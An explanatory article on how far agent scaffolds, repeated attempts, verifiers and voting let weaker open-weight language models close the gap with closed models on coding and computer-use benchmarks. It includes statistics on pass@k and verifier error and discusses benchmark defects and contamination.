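# How far open agent scaffolds and inference-time compute offset weaker open-weight models

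## What is being compared: models, scaffolds and attempts

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numeric parameters set by training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's interface. The best closed models have usually outperformed the best open-weight ones, including on agentic tasks, where a model has to complete a job over many steps instead of answering one question. Scores on these tasks also depend on the scaffold and on inference-time compute. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the action loop. Inference-time compute is the computation used while the model works on a task, and it can take the form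 of longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change both, and researchers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 measuring how far that makes up for a weaker model.

The answer matters for safety because a downloaded model runs where no provider sees it. The developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the parameters permanently removes those options. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it, as time for defenders to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that lag at four to seven months for hacking skills. AISI says it probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly because it did no specific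 elicitation, which is work to bring out what a model can already do through prompting, scaffolding or more compute. If elicitation improves performance a lot, and improves open-weight models more than closed ones, defenders have less time than the measured lag suggests.

### One bug, repaired by an agent

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames with a line break at the end. Its validators checked names against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, and in Python `$` matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break. The human fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end.

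This repair is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the set-up. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should continue to, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The change succeeds only if every test passes.

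The model itself produces only text. If it writes a command to search the repository for the validator, the scaffold has to run the command, add the output to the conversation and call the model again. The research group Epoch AI describes a simple scaffold of this kind in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action per turn, then receives the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. Its tools are a command shell, a file editor and a tool for applying patches. The machine has no network access, and Epoch deletes all version history later than the issue so that the model cannot look up the human fix. Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation every turn, token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A model that goes over 2 million fresh tokens, or 20 million cached ones, has to submit whatever it has. The full record of an attempt, including the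 model's outputs, its actions and their results, is called a trajectory.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, model and harness. In their account the model supplies language understanding, reasoning, planning and proposals for action. They divide the harness into six parts, which are easy to find in the Django case:

- an observation interface (how much of a file or an error message reaches the model)
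- a context manager (what stays in the prompt as the conversation grows)
- a control loop (when to call the model again and when to stop)
- an action interface (which commands exist)
- a store for files and notes
- a layer for verification and permissions

Epoch's scaffold keeps most of these simple. A more elaborate scaffold might run the existing test suite after every edit and send the failures back to the model, which would help a model that edits competently but doesn't check its work. It would help less with a model that lacks knowledge of how the dollar sign behaves, unless one of the failures happened to reveal the answer.

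### Counting successes

Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same model in the same scaffold may fix a bug in one attempt and fail in the next. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, whether or not anyone can tell which attempt succeeded.

To estimate it, an evaluator runs a task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the c successes. Then

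pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the groups of k runs that one could draw from the n. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. What remains after the subtraction is the share of groups with at least one success. With 10 runs and 3 successes, pass@1 comes to 1 − 7/10, or 30%, and pass@5 to 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. If fewer than k runs failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 100%. (The tempting shortcut of taking 30% as the true rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%, and errs low on average.) The benchmark's figure is the mean over its tasks. Add a second task that failed all 10 times, and pass@1 for the pair is 15% and pass@5 about 46%.

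The 46% pass@5 is useful only if someone can recognise a successful attempt. A verifier is anything that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A selector is a procedure that picks one of several attempts without seeing the hidden answer, for instance by running tests that the model wrote itself. Suppose a selector finds a correct repair 60% of the time on the first task and cannot find one on the second. Its average is 30%, which covers 15 of the 31 points between pass@1 and pass@5. This share is called the gap recovered. It is about 49% here and would be zero if the selector picked at random.

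Chance also affects comparisons between scaffolds, so careful studies run the same model and scaffold on the same tasks a second time. On the July 2026 leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 70.7% in Google's own scaffold and 70.3% in the benchmark team's Terminus 2. Each figure has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so there is no detectable difference between the two scaffolds. The older Gemini 3 Pro scores eight points lower in Google's scaffold than in Terminus 2, a gap well outside the margins of error.

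### Helping a model without changing it

Someone with a fixed model can put it in a better scaffold, let it make more attempts and select among them, or let each attempt run longer, with more reasoning or more steps. Holders of open-weight models can also train them further, but this changes the parameters and so produces a different model. The results of further training are weak evidence about the effects of scaffolds or inference-time compute.

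In practice, the effects of these kinds of help are hard to separate. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept an OpenAI model fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and replaced OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus 2, and accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget per task, so they concluded that Terminus 2 had slowed the model but had not limited what it could do. Under a tight time limit, a measured difference between scaffolds can therefore be mostly an effect of the budget.

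### Better than what?

Claims that a scaffold "closes the gap" can rest on different comparisons between scores. In an invented example, a weak model scores 40% in an ordinary scaffold and 50% in an improved one, while a strong model scores 52% and 61% in the same two scaffolds.

The weak model gained 10 points, which shows that the scaffold works but doesn't compare the model with the strong one. If the strong model stays in its ordinary scaffold, the weak model's deficit falls from 12 points to 2, and this is the comparison that makes headlines. If both models get the same scaffold and the same budget, the deficit falls only from 12 points to 11.

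If evaluators already worry about what a strong closed model did without help in an ordinary test, it is reasonable to ask whether a downloaded model with help can now do the same. This comparison can't show that the lag has shrunk, because users of the closed model can adopt the improved scaffold too.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. A search tool called WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points to the scores of the models that received it, enough to reverse the order of the open-weight MiniMax 2.5 and the closed Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from the tool's vendor. Zhang and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that one scaffold helps some models more than others (an interaction), but the near-equal gains suggest otherwise. If every model gains about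 two points, the order reverses when MiniMax has the tool and Claude does not, and hardly changes when both have it.

Giving every model the same scaffold or budget also has difficulties. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked harness, one scaffold for all models, as a valid design, but the resulting ranking holds only for that scaffold, which may suit one of the models better than the others. Their alternative is a factorial design, which runs every model in every scaffold and so shows directly how models and scaffolds interact, but it is expensive. "The same budget" is also ambiguous, because it can mean equal tokens or equal money. AISI estimates that, at list prices, 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek would therefore get about seventy attempts for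 each of Claude's if the two had equal money, rather than the one it gets with equal tokens.

Many experiments also use a small closed model as the weak party. Their results bear on open-weight models only by analogy.

### The benchmarks and their defects

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discard the faulty ones.

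Many faults survived. In early 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material defects in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name that the issue never mentions, and others check for features that it never requests. Other tests are too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites work in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and changed the rank of all 30. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, four maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them.

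Contamination, meaning that a model saw the tasks or their solutions in training, is just as serious. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern and the line numbers of the fix. OpenAI found similar memorization in every frontier model it tested. The top score had reached 97.0% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), and the evaluation company Vals AI had archived the benchmark as saturated. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks are extremely hard or impossible to pass legitimately, yet a model scoring 97% fails only 15. If Vals AI graded with the original tests, the model passed at least 67 of those 82 defective tasks, and memorization is the most likely explanation for many of those passes.

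Contamination distorts comparisons between scaffolds less than it distorts the scores themselves. *BenchChecker* (2026) removes contaminated tasks and recomputes the leaderboards. Top results fall by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on a related multilingual benchmark. On the multilingual benchmark, scaffolds around the same model differ in their relative drop by at most 3.3 points, because the model remembers the same material in either scaffold. Contamination can still distort comparisons between models. Comparisons over time can also mislead, since Epoch's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits.

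OSWorld tests how well a model uses a computer. The model gets an instruction and operates ordinary applications on a Linux virtual machine by mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the machine's final state, however the model reached it. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark's 361 tasks and judged about 10% invalid because of serious errors. Another 15% need only a terminal, and in a further 30% Python scripts can replace much of the clicking, so a scaffold that lets the model run code may raise the score without making the model any better at using the graphical interface. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, addressed more than 300 issues in its 2025 revision, OSWorld-Verified, and kept editing the tasks afterwards. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a best verified result of 90.2% in August 2026, compared with a human baseline of 72% on the original version. Epoch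 AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, from system administration to training a small model. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, *Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of agents barely changed. By September 2026, the leading agent scored 87.4% and every task had been solved at least once, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

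This kind of saturation makes gaps between models look small. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0, both times in the same scaffold. On 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team measured GLM-5.2 at 5.1%, against 33.8% for Fable 5 in that scaffold. For version 4.0, the team dropped eight tasks, fixed 19 others and gave every task an eight-hour limit. It dropped two of the eight because their solutions had become public and two because current models always solved them.

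In late November 2026 the top entry in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* was an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 67.2%, ahead of the closed models Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%), though on 66 tasks a two-point lead is little more than one task. The model's parameters have been free to download since early November, but there are about 2.8 trillion of them, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so running a copy takes data-centre hardware. Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the training, and reports that the released version scored 81% on a test of hacking skill where an unrestricted version reached 90.5%. An open-weight model can therefore match closed ones at general terminal work and still lag in cybersecurity, where governments watch the gap most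 closely.

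## When more attempts can replace a stronger model: the mathematics

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on every attempt, independently of its other attempts. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is the coverage of a single task. For any p above zero, it approaches 100% as k grows, which is why repeated attempts look like a substitute for a stronger model. But a 95% chance of at least one success requires 5 attempts when p is 0.5, 59 when p is 0.05 and about 3,000 when p is 0.001.

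### Why the average success rate misleads

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and an average success rate doesn't show the mix. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model's chance of solving each one per attempt is p = 0.5 for five tasks, p = 0.05 for three and p = 0 for the last two. Its pass@1 is 26.5%. Applying the formula as if every task had p = 0.265 predicts almost perfect coverage after 32 attempts. Actual expected coverage is about 74%, and it can never exceed 80% because the model never solves two of the tasks.

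| Attempts per task | Actual coverage | Coverage predicted from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 91.5% |
| 32 | 74.2% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 79.8% | over 99.9% |

The five easy tasks supply nearly all the successes in a single attempt, and a few attempts are enough to solve all five. Further successes on them add nothing to coverage, but using the average in effect spreads those surplus successes over the other tasks, including the two that the model can't do. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that replacing unequal difficulties with their mean always overstates the coverage of repeated attempts, even when the attempts at each task are independent. A task with a tiny p can also go unsolved, like one with p = 0, if the budget or deadline runs out before an attempt succeeds.

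On a task drawn at random from these ten, the first attempt succeeds 26.5% of the time. If the first five attempts fail, the task is probably one of the hard or impossible ones, so a sixth attempt succeeds only about 4% of the time.

A strong model that solves the three groups of tasks with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has a pass@1 of 65%. The weak model overtakes that score with 14 attempts per task, provided someone can recognise the successes. But if both models get 32 attempts per task, the strong model covers 99% of the tasks and the weak model 74%. The gap narrows from 38.5 points with one attempt each to 25 points with 32, and about 19 of those 25 points come from the two tasks that the weak model never solves.

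Real benchmarks contain tasks of widely varying difficulty. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted coverage c with the curve log c ≈ a·k^b, where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark, and found the fit useful but less exact than the scaling laws for training. The curve was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributed the slower improvement across a benchmark to its very hard tasks. The shortfall in coverage follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p over the tasks follows a power law near zero. In the simplest case, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

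The last tasks take many more attempts to solve when the shortfall follows a power law than when it shrinks exponentially. Each halving of an exponential shortfall takes the same number of extra attempts. If the shortfall instead shrinks as k^(−α), each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α), according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), so the total doubles if α is 1 and quadruples if α is 0.5. If the model has no chance of solving some tasks, the curve levels off below 100% whatever α is.

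### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

So far someone has always recognised a success. In practice a verifier checks one attempt after another, and the procedure stops at the first that it accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the procedure starts again exactly where it was. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

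p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept some answer, but they don't change this probability, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the expression.

With unlimited attempts and a verifier with f = 0.1, the weak model's success rate on the ten invented tasks is about 56%, below the strong model's 65% in one attempt. On the two impossible tasks, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer. With f = 0.01, the weak model reaches about 75%, so a better verifier can put it ahead here when more attempts can't. False rejections matter less. If f is zero, they only add attempts. Otherwise they also lower the success rate, because they remove right answers from the accepted ones but leave the wrong ones. A verifier that rejects half of all right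 answers lowers the 34% to 21%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this ceiling and measured it on models that are now old. They used HumanEval and MBPP, which are collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier that accepted or rejected solutions, and the extended tests determined whether solutions were correct. The researchers used at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often. For some weaker models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by the closed model GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models catch up.

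Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile code that passes weak tests. That may be true, but part of the pattern follows from the formula, since a lower p reduces the share of right answers among the accepted ones even if f is the same for every model. The effect also depends on the quality of the tests, and exercises with poor tests accounted for most of it. A proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so f is zero and this ceiling does not apply.

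A wrong answer that passes the verifier can also do harm, for instance as a bug in software that people use. To model this, Stroebl and colleagues divide tasks into easy and hard ones. With values taken from the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13) and f is 0.25. On the first attempt, the verifier accepts a right answer 56% of the time and a wrong one 11% of the time. If it rejects two attempts, the task is almost certainly hard, and on the third attempt it accepts a right answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 21% of the time. If the harm from accepting a wrong answer equals the benefit of accepting a right one, the best policy is to stop after two attempts, even when computation is free. In their measurements with four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, the best number of attempts was five or fewer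 when the harm was four times the benefit.

### Amplifying a weak signal

A verifier of this kind judges each attempt on its own and stops at the first acceptance. A selector that generates several attempts first and then compares them may need only a fairly weak signal. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a model proposes k candidates. A critic reviews each candidate m times, and a single rejection eliminates it. A comparator then votes r times on which is better in each pair of surviving candidates, and the procedure picks the candidate that wins the most pairings.

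They distinguish coverage from identifiability, which is whether anything tells a good candidate apart from the bad ones, and use a guessing game to prove that coverage doesn't guarantee identifiability. All but one of M options are good, and the model proposes options uniformly at random. With M = 100, 99% of its proposals are good. But the proposals look the same whichever option is bad, so even a million of them give a selector no information about which option to avoid. That information has to come from running the code, checking the proof, or asking a reviewer who knows something about the task.

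Where such information exists, the probability that the procedure picks a bad candidate, or ends up with none, is at most

ε_prop + k² · exp(−βm − 2rσ²).

The symbols mean the following:

- ε_prop is the probability that none of the k candidates is good. If the candidates are independent and each is good with probability at least α, it is at most (1 − α)^k.
- k² is a generous upper limit on the number of pairs made up of one good and one bad candidate. Each such pair is an opportunity for a mistake.
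- β is the probability that one critic call rejects a bad candidate, and m is the number of critic calls per candidate.
- σ is the comparator's edge over a coin toss. Shown a good and a bad candidate, it votes for the good one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. The number of votes per pair, r, is odd so that there are no ties.

The second term shrinks exponentially as m and r grow, so any edge above zero is sufficient with enough votes, though the number required can be large. With eight candidates, no critic and a comparator that is right 60% of the time (σ = 0.1), the bound guarantees a selection error below 1% only with at least 439 votes per pair. If the comparator is right 70% of the time, 111 are enough. The bound depends on the square of σ, so halving the edge quadruples the number of votes needed. These figures are pessimistic because the proof adds up the worst case over every pair.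 On SWE-bench Verified, with the small closed model GPT-5.4 nano, most of the gain came from the first vote per pair.

The bound also assumes that the critic never rejects a good candidate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues relax this by adding a term mγ, where γ is the probability that one critic call wrongly rejects a good candidate. If γ is 2%, five calls can add as much as 10 percentage points of error. Calling the critic more often removes more bad candidates but also increases the risk of losing the only good one.

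### Correlated votes and blind spots

The exponential gain requires repeated votes on the same pair to be independent. This is a strong assumption when all the votes come from one model, because a model that misjudges a patch once may make the same mistake every time.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents the problem as a hidden failure that affects all nine members of a panel at once. As an invented example, suppose each voter errs 20% of the time normally and 80% of the time during a shared failure, and shared failures occur in one case out of ten. A single voter then errs 26% of the time. Nine independent voters with that error rate would produce a wrong majority 5.7% of the time, but nine voters subject to shared failures do so 11.6% of the time. Adding more voters would push the independent panel's error rate towards zero.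 The error rate of the panel with shared failures would never fall below 10%, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely whenever a shared failure occurs.

Milder dependence has a similar effect. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate of a majority vote with infinitely many voters when every vote depends partly on a common random factor. If each voter is right 80% of the time and a quarter of the variation is shared, the error rate is 4.6%.

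If the comparator picks a bad candidate over a good one more often than not, σ is negative and repeating the comparison makes the wrong choice more likely. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found such a case on CommonGen, where a model must write text containing a list of required concepts. Using comparisons to choose among five outputs from the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered success from 80.5% to 73.0%.

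Plain majority voting on answers can also lower accuracy. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over five answers scored 56.7% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for a single answer. The paper's explanation is that voting amplifies errors on problems with p below 0.5, which is slightly too strong. A right answer with p = 0.3 still tends to win if the wrong answers are all different, and loses if one wrong answer is more common. The drop amounts to four of the competition's 30 problems, so chance may account for some of it.

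No selector can fix a blind spot, which is a case where the model has no chance of proposing a good candidate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues split ε_prop into B + R_k. B is the probability of facing a blind spot. R_k is the probability that the model could propose a good candidate but fails to in all k attempts, and it goes to zero as k grows. In the ten invented tasks, B is 20% and R_k is about 6% after 32 attempts.

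Experiments cannot measure B directly. A model that fails a task 32 times may have p = 0, but a model with p = 9% would also fail all 32 attempts about one time in twenty. The share of tasks still unsolved when coverage plateaus is therefore only an upper limit on B. Adding candidates from a second model lowers B only if that model has some chance of solving tasks where the first has none.

### Errors that accumulate over many steps

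On an agentic task, one bad step can ruin the rest. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error is fatal, a task of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while a model that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. A difference between models that is barely noticeable on single questions can therefore make a long task feasible for one and not the other.

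Steps in a real task aren't independent, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that a simple bound still holds. If each step goes wrong with probability at most ε, given everything that happened before it, then a task of L steps fails with probability at most Lε. This guarantees 90% success over 100 steps if each step fails at most one time in a thousand. L also multiplies the blind-spot term, so a long task is more exposed to steps that the model can't do.

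At a 99% success rate per step, repeating a whole 1,000-step task until it succeeds takes about 23,000 runs on average. Correcting errors as they happen takes far less compute. Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent redoes any step the check rejects. By the formula for the first accepted answer, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 36%.

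Voting at each step can do better still, and needs no separate check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask the model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Against a single wrong alternative, the right answer wins this race with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At 99% accuracy per step, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps to 90% and takes about 2,040 model calls. Requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9% and takes about 3,060 calls. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

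They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small closed model, the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from confused reasoning, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

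This is close to the best case for a weak model. Once voting brings both a weak and a strong model close to 100%, comparing them under equal treatment no longer separates them, and the price of a correct step matters instead. Meyerson and colleagues projected that gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, would be the cheapest of those they considered. However, they used gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because its interface was more reliable than that of the service hosting gpt-oss-20B.

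The conditions are demanding, though. The experimenters supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model never had to plan. Each call has to cover few steps, because two long answers rarely agree in every detail and the expected cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. The formula also requires the right answer to be more likely than the wrong one at every step, and errors to be independent. In two test runs on 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times, which supports independence for this puzzle. Even so, one step of the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

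These conditions fail on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on it, again with the optimal strategy in the prompt. The models got most moves right almost every time, but they got a few wrong more than half the time. This happened from n = 12 for the small closed model o4-mini and at n = 15 for the larger closed model GPT-5.2. At such a step, the majority vote is usually wrong, and adding votes makes that more likely. Later calls can't detect the error because each call receives only the current position. With o4-mini, strict step-by-step decomposition failed beyond n = 11, or 143 moves.

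Their remedy gives the model some context back. It samples several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, the model plays out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the one before it, and the method takes a vote on the disputed move across these continuations. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. With this method, o4-mini reached n = 13, which takes 195 moves. The method can still miss an error at a step the model gets wrong nearly every time, because the first answers will usually agree.

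Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models make errors at largely different positions. A panel of open-weight models might therefore get past steps where any one of them would get stuck, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

Unlike either puzzle, a software repair has no fixed list of steps, and two good edits rarely match word for word, so an agent can't simply count identical answers. It needs a way to judge a step before the work is finished, which a reliable test of the finished work doesn't necessarily provide. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with logic circuits. Checking whether a complete set of inputs switches a circuit on is easy, but deciding whether a partial set can be completed so that it does is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. In the Django repair, the existing tests can show that an edit broke something, but not whether it brought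 the fix closer.

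## The same model in different scaffolds: coding and office tasks

A scaffold affects what information a model receives after each step of a software repair, so a better scaffold might make a weak model noticeably stronger. Liu and Han (2026) tested this directly in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by replacing the whole scaffold while keeping the model and tasks fixed. They compared the resulting differences with those between reruns of the same model in the same scaffold.

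Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds that programmers use in practice. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command shell and never shortens the conversation, so an attempt ends if the conversation outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, start every call with long instructions, and condense the conversation when it gets long. Claude Opus 5.5 is closed. The other six models come from Chinese developers and include the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, which they ran locally.

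The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each model solved. Human annotators estimated that each of these tasks would take a person more than an hour. Where a cell has several numbers, they are results from repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
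| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No scaffold scored highest for every model. HY4-Preview's scores in the three scaffolds differed by up to five tasks in the first run but were identical in the second, which shows why reruns matter.

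Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that a model solves in one run and fails in another. At the median, a rerun flipped 13% of the hard tasks, a change of scaffold also flipped 13%, and a change of model flipped 26%. A scaffold that is reliably better at particular tasks should outperform the others on them again in a second run. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each run. The same scaffold solved it both times in five cases, and a different one did in seven, about what chance would give.

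An experiment with 45 tasks can easily miss a real difference, though. Two runs disagree on about six tasks, and only those tasks help show which scaffold is better. If the runs disagreed on five tasks and one scaffold won all five, the result would still fall short of the usual one-in-20 standard for significance, because a fair coin gives a result that lopsided one time in 16. Six out of six would meet the standard. A true difference of 13 points on the hard tasks would therefore reach significance only about half the time.

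For this reason they also ran four of the models on the easier tasks. They could score 445 of these tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Comparing three pairs of scaffolds on each model gives twelve differences, and for eight of these the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The other four all involve OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

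Even here, a single run could mislead. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference for that run alone. Over both runs, the difference is 1.8 points and not significant.

The same model gave similar results on office work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

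### Where the scaffold did matter

The best-measured exception is Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, where it scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 8 to 9 points lower than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not prompt the model to continue after a cutoff. Reaching the limit ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed, nearly all without changing the repository. Claude Code cut responses short in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended because of a cutoff.

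The limit is a likely cause, but attempts to fix it gave weak results. On 73 affected tasks, Liu and Han raised the limit to 131,000 tokens, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). In a second test, on 41 tasks, they added Claude Code's prompt to continue, and the success rate rose from 58.5% to 63.4%, which chance could easily explain. They had chosen those tasks because the first attempt had failed at the limit, but most new attempts never reached it, so the added prompt was seldom used.

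Of the three scaffolds, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best on the hard tasks in OpenCode, where it solved 27 in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. That is a lead of 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. No attempt hit a time or step limit, so the cause is less clear than in the Qwen case. The lead almost disappears on the easier tasks.

In another exception, turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made no detectable difference in the other two scaffolds.

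### How much of the gap remains

The best open-weight result on the hard tasks is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 27 of 45, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. The gap is 11 tasks (24 points) when both models use OpenCode and 16 or 17 tasks (about 37 points) when both use mini-SWE-agent. For this pair, moving both models from the least favourable scaffold to the most favourable closes about a third of the gap. That probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because OpenCode was chosen after seeing the results and its advantage nearly vanished on the larger set of tasks. The Qwen models, which need much less hardware, never solved more than 20.

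Contamination makes the size of this gap less certain than the comparison between scaffolds, and cutting off the network does not prevent it.

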